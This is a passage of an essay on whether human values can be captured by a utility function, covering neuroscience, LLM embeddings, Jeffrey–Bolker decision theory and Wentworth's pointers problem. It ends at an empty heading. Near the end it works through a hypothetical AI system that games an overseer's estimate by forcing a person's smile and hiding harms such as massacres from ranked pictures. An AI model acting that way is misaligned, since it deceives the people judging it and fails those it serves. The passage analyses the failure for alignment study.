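Researchers first infer how much a monkey values each juice from its choices between different amounts of them. For example, if it chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice when offered both, one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it. The researchers then look for neurons whose activity follows these values rather than the amount of liquid. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises the findings. Some cells track the value of one of the juices on offer,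 others track which juice the monkey chooses, and a third group tracks the value of the chosen juice, whichever it is. A cell in the third group should respond equally whether the monkey chooses one drop of grape or three drops of apple, just as a utility function would assign both the same value.

In people, overlapping brain regions respond to the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery, according to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review of research on whether people can compare very different goods. One area also tracks the rate at which people exchange money for the sight of attractive faces. Banknotes are valuable only because of social convention, so something whose value people learn from their culture can apparently engage the same regions as a pleasant taste. Millidge's account requires such a connection between learned concepts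 and reward.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain does not need to compute value at all. A driver who has learned to brake at red lights can do so without comparing the utilities of stopping and going. Animals might make many of their choices this way. If so, a neuron's activity might correlate with an option's value only because it tracks something that usually accompanies value, such as how attentive the animal is.

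Experiments that interfere with the brain could show whether these signals affect choices, but the results so far conflict. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt a monkey's decisions, but *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that choices stayed the same when researchers switched off the medial part of this area. This doesn't directly contradict the monkey experiments, because the value neurons that *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes are in the central part. However, *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or switching off the orbitofrontal cortex has had conflicting effects, and that several other regions also represent value. If several regions contribute to choices, an animal might choose normally without one of them.

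The monkey experiments show that an animal can trade one good against another fairly consistently without language. Millidge can accept this because he makes an exception for basic drives such as thirst. If Hayden and Niv are right, his account would need a larger change, since there might be nothing in Nora's brain that corresponds to the score V in the toy model. A utility function could still describe her choices, but only on the behaviouristic interpretation.

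### Value concepts inside language models

Language models allow another test, because they learn mostly from text. Millidge predicts that an AI system trained on roughly the data people learn from will form value concepts similar to human ones. As informal evidence, he noted in 2023 that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. He doubted that OpenAI's trainers had ever rated such songs, and suspected that the model had learned a general good-to-bad dimension and placed the two politicians on it. He couldn't check this, because the training data were confidential.

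*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) looks for such a dimension directly. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a text. If each text had only two numbers, one could plot the texts as points on a graph, and the points might form a long, thin cloud. The line along the cloud's length is the first principal component, the direction in which the texts differ most. Calculating it requires no human ratings.

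In some models, a text's position along this one direction predicted people's judgments of wellbeing about as well as BERT, an older language model that researchers had trained for the task. The first 10 to 50 components together often matched the best results then available. With 50 components, the score is a weighted sum of the text's positions, as in the toy model of Nora's values, but with 50 coordinates instead of two. The researchers describe the single direction as a reasonable utility function.

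Even if a direction predicts human judgments of wellbeing perfectly, the model might contain that information without using it. To test whether the model uses the direction, a researcher could shift the model's internal numbers along it while the model is answering, and see whether the model then rates the same situation as better or worse. The shift should also leave unrelated answers unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a comparable intervention in 2016, when they found a direction for gender in a set of word embeddings and used it to remove some of the gender bias.

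The study shows that human writing contains a lot of information about what people consider a good life, and that a model can extract it without special training. It can't show that people got their values from language, because a model's value concepts would look much the same whether language had created the values or only recorded them. Children, for example, dislike pain before they can name it. When they grow up, they write sentences in which pain is bad, and the model learns from those sentences.

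### Which version survives

The narrow version looks wrong. Some people with hardly any language can still reason, and most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge whichever language they read the dilemma in. The broad version fits the evidence better, especially if a foreign language weakens people's access to norms they learned as children. But that is partly because few of these experiments could have refuted it. The broad version would be much harder to defend if people who grew up with very little language turned out to share their neighbours' views on fairness, loyalty and honesty.

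## Whether values are real if they exist only as concepts

When Millidge writes that values exist "in the latent space and not in reality", he probably means that nothing outside the mind corresponds to our concepts of values, just as nothing corresponds to the concept of a unicorn. He can't have meant it literally, because a latent space is part of reality. Nora's concept of generosity is a pattern of connections in her brain, and a stroke could destroy it. Millidge also writes in his essay that "Human values exist" and guide the actions of real people.

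Many of the things people value are more than concepts. Ruth wants her father not to be in pain, and he either is or isn't, whatever concepts anyone has. What "Ruth's values" refers to is harder to say. Someone could list her father, his pain, the two jobs and all her thoughts about them without finding a separate object called her values. People can also value something that doesn't exist, and this can still affect what they do. A man may get up early to light candles because he wants the approval of a saint who never lived.

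A utility function for Ruth requires a ranking of her options, but it doesn't require her values to exist as an object. Anyone who tries to learn the function, though, needs to know what would make a guess about it wrong. Many proposals assume that a person has a true reward function and offer a procedure for finding it. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, report Stuart Armstrong's objection that nobody has satisfactorily defined this function, and that it is hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined.

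### Values as a description

Turchin and Denkenberger's review covers 22 authors up to early 2019, who disagree widely. Some think values are hidden in the brain, while others think they appear only in behaviour, such as choices and expressions of approval. Some of the simplest theories need only a desire for as much pleasure as possible, or drives to survive and reproduce. The most complex need a table that links every concept to rewards.

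Turchin has also argued that "human values" is a theorist's construct, and that people have no stable, ordered set of preferences that the phrase refers to. He compares values to a mountain with several summits, which we could describe as one mountain, two or three, depending on how closely we look. By contrast, if a programmer gives an agent a utility function, that function exists regardless of who observes the agent. Turchin accepts that people state preferences, but doubts that a deeper level of true values produces those statements.

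Part of Turchin's evidence is that circumstances strongly affect behaviour. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 63% of those with plenty of time helped him, but only 10% of those in a hurry did. Turchin also cites the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, who put the correlation between people's traits or past behaviour and what they do in a new situation at no more than 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between people.

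These findings show that we can't predict much from the values people profess, but the students may still have had stable values. A student may want both to help and to be on time, and a utility function that gives weight to both would predict less help from students who are late.

The mountain is also a weaker example than Turchin needs. Surveyors can disagree about how many mountains there are and still agree on the height of every point. Similarly, there may be no fact about how many values Ruth has, even if her options have a definite ranking. The example would be stronger if the heights depended on the surveyor's method. Something like this happened with the gamblers, who ranked bets differently when they chose between them than when they priced them.

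### Values as a fictional character

John Wentworth and David Lorell think values are real in the way a fictional character is. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they imagine a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. One-off code generated the video, so no squirgle exists outside the video. A viewer can still recognise the squirgle when it reappears, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch she had missed. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that it helps her compress the pictures. It does so because describing one object seen from many angles takes less space than describing every picture separately.

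For values, the reward signals in a person's brain play the role of the screen. Wentworth and Lorell think the brain treats these signals as evidence about what the person values. In their view, her actual values are a consistent valuation that would explain the signals compactly, and she can be wrong about them, as a reader can be wrong about Harry Potter. They admit that the existence of such a valuation is an empirical claim. If there isn't one, a sceptic is right to deny that her beliefs about her values are about anything.

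Wentworth and Lorell use this account to distinguish changes in values from changes in beliefs about values. If one squirgle turns into another, the squirgle has changed, but if the viewer notices a feathery patch that was always visible, only her beliefs have changed. People's rewards change when they grow older or have children, and Wentworth and Lorell count these as changes in values. But a man who thinks he values power may find that he hates trampling on others to get it, and realise that he would always have hated it. He has then corrected a mistaken belief about his values, which are the same as before.

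Whether a person's values have changed depends on which description of her rewards is shorter, one with a single valuation throughout or one with a separate valuation for each period. Suppose a single valuation takes 300 symbols to write down, and listing the rewards it fails to explain, before and after a woman has her first child, takes another 900, for a total of 1,200. Separate valuations for the two periods take 600 symbols. If listing the rewards they fail to explain takes another 400, the total is 1,000, so her values changed. If it takes another 700, the total is 1,300 and the single valuation is better. A commenter raised the case of rats that like salt only when they lack it. Their rewards change, but one valuation may cover both states if they value keeping their bodies in balance.

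Wentworth and Lorell also want to exclude some rewards as unreliable. When half the screen turns blue, the viewer concludes that the television is faulty, not that half the squirgle has become a blue square. They think someone who feels a drug rush should likewise conclude that the drug is interfering with her rewards.

Byrnes replied that some people say they love the drug. He thinks people differ in how they feel about the idea of themselves pursuing it. Those who find the idea pleasant think of the drug as something they want, while those who find it unpleasant, perhaps for social reasons, think of the craving as an intrusion. Someone whose allergy pill makes her drowsy may resent the tiredness at first and later decide that she just wants to go to bed.

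One answer to Byrnes was that the model can already assign different values to a drug and to oneself pursuing it, but this doesn't settle which rewards to exclude. An addict's rewards may be very regular, and so compress well. We can know how televisions break without knowing anything about squirgles, but we can't call a craving a malfunction without already having some view of what the person really values. That view is another example of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

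Another commenter imagined a person who loses all his reward signals but can program new ones. He would probably try to restore his old excitement at solving problems, so his values would determine his rewards instead of the other way round. The reply compared him to the owner of a messaging app who restores a wiped database from a temporary copy. The database is still normally the authority on what users wrote, and the restoration is just an unusual exception. But if Millidge is right that the cortex influences the rewards that train it, something similar happens all the time, and a person's rewards depend partly on what she already believes she values.

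The discussion also compares values to temperature. In a simple model of a gas, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Even someone who knew every velocity could only estimate the temperature, and with 100 particles the typical error would be about 8%. Knowing more about the particles would not remove that error. A latent variable can therefore obey exact equations even if observation can't determine it exactly.

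Values of this kind are compatible with a utility function. In the discussion's rough picture, people maximise expected utility, averaging over their uncertainty about their values. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that she cares most about her father, which would give the nearby job a utility of 1 and the distant one 0. Otherwise she cares most about her career, and the utilities are 0.2 and 1. The nearby job has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the distant one 0.4. This calculation assumes that a unit of utility means the same whichever she cares about most, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee.

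### Values without a coherent system

Unlike Turchin, Millidge thinks values exist, as the output of a computation in the brain. He also thinks they are highly compressible, a view close to Wentworth and Lorell's, but he expects no coherent system behind them. The three positions differ largely over how much a short, consistent valuation would leave unexplained, though none of their proponents offers a measurement. Turchin would expect it to leave a lot unexplained, while Wentworth and Lorell would expect it to leave fairly little. Millidge would expect it to be a useful summary with exceptions that no refinement could remove.

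If Millidge is right, nobody could align an AI system exactly with human values, because there is no single set of values to match. The closest possibility would be to copy one person's values, which he thinks would doom everyone else. If even a slight mismatch led to disaster, he would give up on aligning extremely capable systems and focus on limiting what AI can do. In 2023 he thought the early evidence from language models mostly suggested some margin for error.

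### Values and goodness

In November 2025, Wentworth argued in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that what people value often differs from what others teach them to value. For example, a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality usually remains attracted to men, but may also feel ashamed. Wentworth suggests that people can find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which ones they long for. He uses "goodness" to mean the messages people spread about what others should value, such as not stealing, obeying authority and not picking one's nose. Some of these messages help people trust one another, while others seem designed to make children easier to manage.

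Wentworth doesn't recommend ignoring goodness, because a person who acted only on the feelings of the moment could end up friendless, broke or in prison. In a follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button*, he claims that people can keep the good parts while rejecting goodness as a whole. A commenter asked how anyone would identify the good parts.

Byrnes thought Wentworth had left out norms that people have made their own. He described a 12-year-old girl who is passionate about a style of dress she copied from older teenagers, and who would be insulted to hear that she likes it only because she got it from other people. Wentworth agreed that the style is part of her values if it excites her in itself, but not if she mainly wants to be liked. So he accepts that a value someone learned from her culture can be her own.

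Longing may also be too narrow a test. One commenter firmly believes in helping sick friends but finds it annoying to deliver their groceries. Another asked whether values are the things that trigger our feelings or the feelings themselves, because if they are the feelings, we might one day satisfy our values by triggering those feelings artificially. Wentworth answered that values are, loosely speaking, the things, and definitely not the feelings. His answer fits Ruth, who wants her father to be comfortable and wouldn't be satisfied with a pill that made her believe he was.

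The same commenter imagined a sadist who loves torturing animals but has learned that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist might still have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. He accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do it. He also said that heroin can overwrite a person's values, although the earlier post treats a drug rush as bad evidence about values that haven't changed. Both could be true if a single rush is bad evidence about a person's values but a long addiction changes them.

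*Don't Use the Phrase "Human Values"* recommends specifying whose preferences one means, and whether these are their present preferences or the ones they would have after reflection. It recommends the term "moral goodness" for discussing what is morally good. Wentworth defends the vague phrase in *The Ambiguity of "Human Values" Is a Feature, Not a Bug* because it doesn't commit the speaker to any view of what kind of thing values are. The vagueness is convenient in conversation, but a designer who fits a function to Nora's judgments has to decide whether to ask her what she longs for or what she approves of.

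A participant in the dialogue *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* suggests that recent language models have grasped what goodness is and no longer just reflect human values. If so, goodness would be a concept that very different minds arrive at independently. Models that learn from human writing are poor evidence for this, because they could all have picked up the concept from that writing.

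### Chess, money and dignity

People invented the rules of chess, but those rules have definite consequences. White has exactly 20 possible first moves, and computers have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, every position has a definite value under perfect play, although nobody knows the value of the starting position. The rules have changed over time, but they were equally exact in eighteenth-century England, when a player who stalemated his opponent lost the game instead of drawing it as he would today.

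Money exists only because people accept it, yet £1,000 at 5% interest, compounded annually, grows to exactly £1,102.50 in two years. This exactness applies only to what the rules for counting money cover. They don't cover how much £50 matters to Ruth's father, so no bank can calculate it.

Suppose a confused old man in hospital keeps pulling out his feeding tube. One nurse thinks that tying his hands would violate his dignity. Another thinks that letting him starve would violate it more. Both understand the word and agree that dignity matters, but this doesn't commit them to any rule that covers the feeding tube, or to any procedure for settling the question. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) makes a similar complaint about words such as "freedom", which leave open how and when they apply. Chess players, by contrast, agree before they start on rules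 that determine which moves are legal, even in positions nobody has seen before, and an arbiter can apply the same rules if the players argue.

The hospital could write its own definition of dignity, but in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth warns that outside mathematics, people who define a common word for themselves nearly always keep using it in its ordinary sense. If the definition permitted something that all the nurses found degrading, they would conclude that the definition was wrong. Nobody can make that objection to the chess rule for how bishops move. Courts could make dignity more definite by ruling case by case, but their rulings would partly create the answers, just as Priya had to choose her own exchange rate between security and creativity.

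Even complete rules don't guarantee a utility function. Rock, paper, scissors has exact rules, but its moves beat one another in a circle. When a committee votes by majority, its options can also beat one another in a circle.

A ranking also doesn't require written rules, as the wine taster showed. Nora's sense of dignity could work the same way. If she gave consistent answers however people worded the question, a utility function could describe it, even though she learned the concept from her grandmother and dignity is not an object in the world. Millidge's case against a utility function therefore depends on his evidence that people's values conflict and vary with the situation. The origin of values in language may help explain why nobody settled the rules, but it doesn't show that a consistent ranking is impossible.

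## Utility assigned to sentences instead of physical worlds

The input to a utility function that expresses Nora's sense of dignity could be a complete physical description of the world or a sentence such as "the nurse tied his hands". Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that people who talk about utility functions often assume the first kind of input without noticing. He wants them to drop that assumption, but he stays close to ordinary expected utility theory and calls his view conservative.

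Demski rejects a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's preferences are a function from such worlds to real numbers. The function is computable, so a program could calculate the number for any world to any desired accuracy.

### Scoring particles

A reductive function that scores worlds by how generous people are takes a list of particles as input, with no entry labelled "grandmother" or "present". The function has to find the people among the particles and determine who owned what, what each giver intended, and what each could afford. Demski makes this point about beauty and consciousness, arguing that if utility depends on them, the function has to contain detectors for both.

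This works badly for values learned from language. Nora learned what generosity is from remarks about people and presents, and she can't work out from those remarks which arrangements of particles count as generosity. A designer would have to build a definition of generosity into the detector before the function could score any world. The task isn't obviously impossible in principle, since image classifiers already find chairs in grids of pixel values. But nobody will ever have a complete list of the particles in even one room, and the list would be in the wrong terms if physicists decided that the world was made of something else.

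Reductive utility also implies that a full physical description of the world leaves no uncertainty about its value, so any moral facts have to follow from the physical ones. The two nurses who disagreed about the feeding tube could know where every particle in the hospital was and still disagree about dignity. A defender of reductive utility would have to say that one of them had made a mistake, or that they had different utility functions.

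### Desirability without complete worlds

Demski prefers the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, which assigns numbers to propositions. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Ruth's father is in pain" and "it will rain on Sunday" both express propositions, and Ruth can give each a probability and a desirability. Her own acts are propositions too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Ruth takes the nearby job" differs from the others only because she can make it true.

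Older theories start from outcomes whose value is fixed. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as one example. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. In Jeffrey's theory, every proposition is like the swim. A person can always divide it into more specific ones and never has to reach a complete description of the world.

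One rule connects the numbers. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where P is probability and V is desirability. Suppose Ruth wonders whether her father will come to live with her. She thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that he will move in and settle down, which has a desirability of 10, and a probability of 0.6 that he will move in and be homesick, which has a desirability of 2. The desirability of his moving in is therefore

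(0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 3.2 / 0.8 = 4.

She could then divide the homesick case according to whether his old neighbours visit. If visits and no visits were equally likely and had desirabilities of 3 and 1, the average would still be 2 and nothing else would change. She never needs to know the state of the rest of the universe. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, but much easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions".

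The axioms of the theory come from the mathematician Ethan Bolker, beginning with Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*. His theorem guarantees probabilities and desirabilities that obey the rule above if a person's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Ordering:** they are complete and transitive.
- **Continuity:** they have no sudden jumps, in a sense suited to propositions.
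- **Averaging:** if A and B can't both be true and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she ranks A and B equally, "A or B" ranks with them.
- **Impartiality:** a certain test of whether two propositions are equally probable always gives the same answer.

The test uses two equally desirable propositions, A and B, and a third, C, that is more or less desirable than they are. No two of the three can be true together. If "A or C" is as desirable as "B or C", then C shifts both averages by the same amount, so A and B must be equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every such C.

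The theorem also requires the set of propositions to contain the negation of each member and any proposition made by joining members with "or", even infinitely many of them. Every proposition except the contradiction, which the theory leaves unranked, must divide into more specific ones.

Broome points out that averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Theories based on gambles require a person to have preferences between prospects that nobody could arrange, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's theory combines propositions using only the probabilities the person already assigns them.

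The price is that the preferences determine the numbers less tightly. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves only the scale and the zero point open, but Bolker's also allows the probabilities to change. Suppose that Ruth's father will stay in his own house if he doesn't move in with her, and that this has a desirability of 4. Both pairs of columns below then describe the same preferences:

| Proposition | P | V | Other P | Other V |
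|---|---|---|---|---|
| He moves in and settles | 0.2 | 10 | 0.32 | 6.25 |
| He moves in and is homesick | 0.6 | 2 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| He stays in his own house | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The second pair comes from multiplying each probability by 0.1V + 0.6 and dividing each desirability by the same amount. His moving in has a desirability of 4 in both pairs, and her ranking of propositions stays the same as long as every one has a desirability above −6. In general, V can become (aV + b)/(cV + d), with suitable constants and a matching change in the probabilities.

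On the first set of numbers, Ruth thinks her father is as likely to settle in with her as to stay in his own house, while on the second she thinks settling in is more likely. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2020) cites the mathematical result behind this. On an infinite set of propositions, two probability functions that rank the propositions in the same order are identical, so if preferences don't determine the probabilities, they don't determine that order either. An observer who knew only Ruth's ranking therefore couldn't fully separate what she wants from what she expects. The ambiguity disappears if her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, and an observer could also reduce it by asking her which propositions she thinks more likely.

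Assigning utility to propositions instead of worlds doesn't fix gaps or cycles in a ranking, because Bolker's theorem also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Priya, who couldn't rank law against design, still violates completeness. One participant in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post that defends Jeffrey's theory against Savage's, recommends work by the philosopher Richard Bradley that keeps propositions as the objects of preference but allows incomplete attitudes.

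Desirability also measures how welcome it would be to learn that something is true, which can differ from whether one should make it true. Broome discusses two selfish twins who think alike. If both act nicely they get 5 each, and if both act nastily they get 1 each. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets nothing. If each twin is 90% sure that the other will act as she does, "I act nicely" has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. The theory therefore ranks acting nicely higher, even though a twin gets more by being nasty whatever her sister does. Broome considers this ranking a weakness if the theory is meant to guide decisions, but not if it is meant to measure how good things are. An agent built on Jeffrey's theory would thus also need a rule for choosing actions, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that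 the theory is compatible with several.

### A button that someone must push one day

Demski's objection to computability uses the example of a button. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it pushes the button on any day, and −10 if it never does. We can write a history of the world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day.

No program can calculate this utility for every history. Suppose someone gives a program an endless string of zeros and asks for the score to within 1. To answer, the program has to stop after some number of digits, perhaps a million, and print a number between −11 and −9. If the next digit were a 1, the program would read the same million zeros and print the same number, but the correct score would be 10. The same problem arises however many digits the program reads before stopping. If the program waits for a 1, it never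 answers for the history without a push.

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent only needs an expectation that it can update every day. For example, it might start with a probability of 0.1 that it will never push the button, and spread the remaining 0.9 over the days so that each day gets half as much as the one before. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After one day without a push, the probability of "never" rises to 0.1/0.55, about 0.18, and the expected utility falls to about 6.4. After four days it is −2.8, and after ten it is about −9.8. Each update is simple arithmetic, although no program can score the endless history itself. An agent that reasoned this way would push the button on the first day, because any delay carries a risk.

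The limit on computable functions is a barrier in principle, but only for histories that never end. If a man wants to apologise to his brother before he dies, a program could check every day of his life, because his life is finite. But wishes with no deadline, such as the wish that tigers never die out, have the same structure as the button example.

A critical review posted below Demski's essay doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions and disputes that updating expectations is generally easier than computing such functions. Suppose someone writes a random computer program by flipping coins, and pushes the button on day *n* if the program stops after *n* steps. One can calculate the probability of a push on any particular day. But the probability of a push on *some* day is the probability that a random program ever stops, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute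 to arbitrary accuracy. An agent with these beliefs could not compute the expectation that Demski wants it to update.

Demski prefers a looser standard based on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent may change its expectations in any way, provided that nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets. He admits that if waiting had some benefit, such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while always believing that it would push it eventually. Its designers might strongly object to this behavior even though the agent's beliefs would be coherent.

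He also conceded later that he had conflated several points and set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". A theory can assign utility to propositions whether or not it allows uncomputable functions. The detector problem is therefore the better reason to describe human values with propositions, since it would arise even if every history were short.

### Propositions and English

The reviewer agrees that physical states are the wrong input for human preferences, but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey's theory. Demski doesn't explain what language an agent builds its propositions in or how it should revise their desirabilities after an observation. The reviewer also denies that the problem requires giving up utility functions, and cites infra-Bayesian physicalism as a counterexample. This theory of agents keeps the utility function but replaces ordinary expectations with ones suited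 to deeper uncertainty. The reviewer accepts that it has drawbacks.

The complaint about language matters most if values are linguistic constructs, because Jeffrey's propositions are not English sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On this view, two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. Bolker's version does not require complete worlds, but it also treats logically equivalent sentences as one proposition with one desirability.

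People don't always do this, as the disease problem showed. Even someone who wants to be consistent may not notice that two sentences are equivalent. A saver who can't do the sum may prefer "£1,102.50 in two years" to "£1,000 at 5% interest, compounded annually, for two years". We can correct individual mistakes like this, but not all of them. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every pair of sentences in a standard logical language, whether they are equivalent.

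A designer could avoid the problem by scoring sentences directly, as the function V does in the toy model of Nora's values. This would describe Nora more accurately, but whoever chose the wording could change what the system did on her behalf. If the designer scores propositions instead, "a tax on drivers" and "a fund for clean air" get the same score whenever they describe the same policy, and someone has to decide which of Nora's reactions that score should reflect.

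One sentence can also express many propositions. "She gave him £20, which was generous" may be true if she is a student and false if she is a millionaire. "I was there for him" means something different for each speaker, and "there" might mean a hospital ward or the other end of a phone. Somebody has to interpret these sentences before a function on propositions can score them. People do this easily, using what they know about the speaker and the situation, and language models have become good at it. But nobody has a complete list of the facts that can affect an interpretation, so the interpreter has to be learned, much like the detector for generosity. The interpreter does at least start from words, which are far closer than particles to what Nora was taught.

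### Exact readings of "cruel"

Jeffrey's theory also assumes that each proposition has a definite meaning. The sentence "It is cruel to leave a dog alone all day" may not express one exact proposition, even when everyone knows who is speaking and which dog they mean.

Some cases that look vague only need a fuller description. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey's theory to people who are still working out what they value. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first each sees a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so "divide the orange" covers divisions of very different value.

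Suppose the arborist valued dividing the orange at 5, and after some thought she values getting the seeds at 9 and getting only the rind at 1. If she considers the two equally likely, the average is still 5. London and Mohseni require that the value a rational person gives an option now equal the value she expects to give it after thinking more carefully. But the arborist can now propose the division that gives her the seeds, which raises the value of her best option from 5 to 9 and benefits the baker as well. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values in this way has positive expected utility.

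In the model, refining values means specifying more precisely what a person is already committed to. This would help the nurses if "tie his hands" covered both a soft mitten for an hour and a strap all night. But Nora might know exactly how her dog spends the day and still be unable to say whether leaving it alone is cruel. If her concept of cruelty doesn't determine the answer, she has no existing commitment to make more precise.

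One way to handle such a word is to give it a range of exact readings. Suppose "cruel" could reasonably mean leaving a dog alone for more than 6 hours, more than 8 or more than 10. An arrangement is definitely cruel if it is cruel on every reading, definitely not cruel if it is cruel on none, and otherwise a borderline case. Nora has to choose between three arrangements for her working days. Considering only cost and convenience, she gives a paid sitter 2, a neighbour 5 and a distant kennel 3. She subtracts 10 from any arrangement that is cruel:

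| Arrangement | Hours alone | Limit of 6 | Limit of 8 | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitter | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbour | 7 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kennel | 11 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

The kennel comes last on every reading of "cruel", so Nora can reject it even though the word is vague. The sitter ranks above the neighbour on the first reading but below on the other two. As with Priya's two scores, the whole set of functions doesn't settle the choice between them, which matches Nora's own hesitation.

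If the designer picks the 8-hour limit, the function ranks every arrangement, but the designer has decided the borderline cases for her. The limit also creates a sharp drop that isn't in her values. The score doesn't fall if a dog is left alone for 8 hours, but it falls by 10 points if the dog is left a minute longer, so a system that maximised the score and saved money on sitters would tend to leave dogs alone for exactly 8 hours. Whether an act is cruel may also depend on how much the animal suffers, whether the owner knows and what else she could have done, and an exact reading would have to specify how to weigh all these factors against one another.

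A fixed reading also prevents people from extending the word to cases they used to overlook. In 1800 the House of Commons rejected a ban on bull-baiting, and in 1835 Parliament banned it in a law against cruelty to animals. A machine fixed to the majority's reading in 1800 would have kept permitting it.

The designer could instead average over the readings. With equal weights, the neighbour gets (−5 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 1.7, and loses to the sitter. If the first reading gets a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each, the neighbour gets 3 and wins. With enough readings, averaging replaces the sharp drop with a gradual decline, which is probably closer to how Nora thinks about long days alone. But she has no more of an opinion about the weights than about the limit. The range of readings has no exact boundary either, since nobody can say whether a limit of 5 hours and 50 minutes is still a reasonable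 reading of "cruel". More data about how people use the word would show how often they disagree, but it wouldn't reveal an exact limit if their shared concept has none.

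## Translating value concepts into another model of the world

Even if Nora knew exactly what she meant by "happy", an AI system that was supposed to make her friend Maya happy would have to find what corresponds to happiness in its own world model, which might divide the world quite differently from Nora's. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what in the world, or in another agent's world model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. He compares these variables to pointers because they feel to the person using them like real things she can learn about. At the time, he considered this problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

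### Smiles and happiness

Wentworth imagines an ideal maximiser of expected utility, so he sets aside any doubt about whether people have utility functions. Her world model contains many variables, written X. Her utility u(X) depends mostly on the latent ones, such as other people's happiness, and she chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | a, everything she has observed],

which is her expected utility according to her own model. She cares about the true values of the variables but can act only on her estimates, and she may never find out how far apart they were. Someone can hope that a man who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never learn whether he is.

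Nora doesn't have to calculate u for the whole world, because she only needs to compare the parts that her options would change. She can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him. But if nothing she does affects him, we can't infer from her choices how much she values his happiness, even if she plans perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty with the smoker was different, because it arose from the possibility that he was planning badly.

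Suppose Nora thinks there is a probability of 0.5 that Maya is happy. Maya smiles with probability 0.9 if she is happy and 0.1 if she isn't. When Nora sees a smile, her estimate becomes

P(happy | smile) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

If Maya doesn't smile, the estimate falls to 0.1.

Suppose a system can make Maya smile whatever her mood, perhaps by telling her that she is on camera. Nora doesn't know this, so her estimate rises to 0.9, while the real chance that Maya is happy stays at 0.5. Or the system could settle Maya's dispute with her landlord, which would raise the real chance to 0.7. Maya would then smile with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Nora doesn't know about the landlord either, so her estimate would average 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1, or about 0.63. A system that maximised Nora's estimate would therefore force the smile, because 0.9 is more than 0.63,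 while one that maximised Maya's happiness would settle the dispute, because 0.7 is more than 0.5.

Nora could protect herself by being suspicious, but she would then learn less from honest smiles. If she thought there was a one-in-four chance that the system had forced the smile, seeing it would raise her estimate only to 0.74.

In Wentworth's own example, people rank possible worlds from pictures that a system shows them. They give low ranks to the few worlds where they notice mass graves, usually in pictures of news reports, but overlook the killing in other worlds. The system may infer that they prefer massacres to go unreported. Having people rank the system's actions instead would work for someone who had an accurate world model and unlimited time to think, and who knew where each action fitted into her model. But a medieval farmer couldn't have ranked a plan for genetic engineering,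 because his world model didn't include genes.

### When nothing matches

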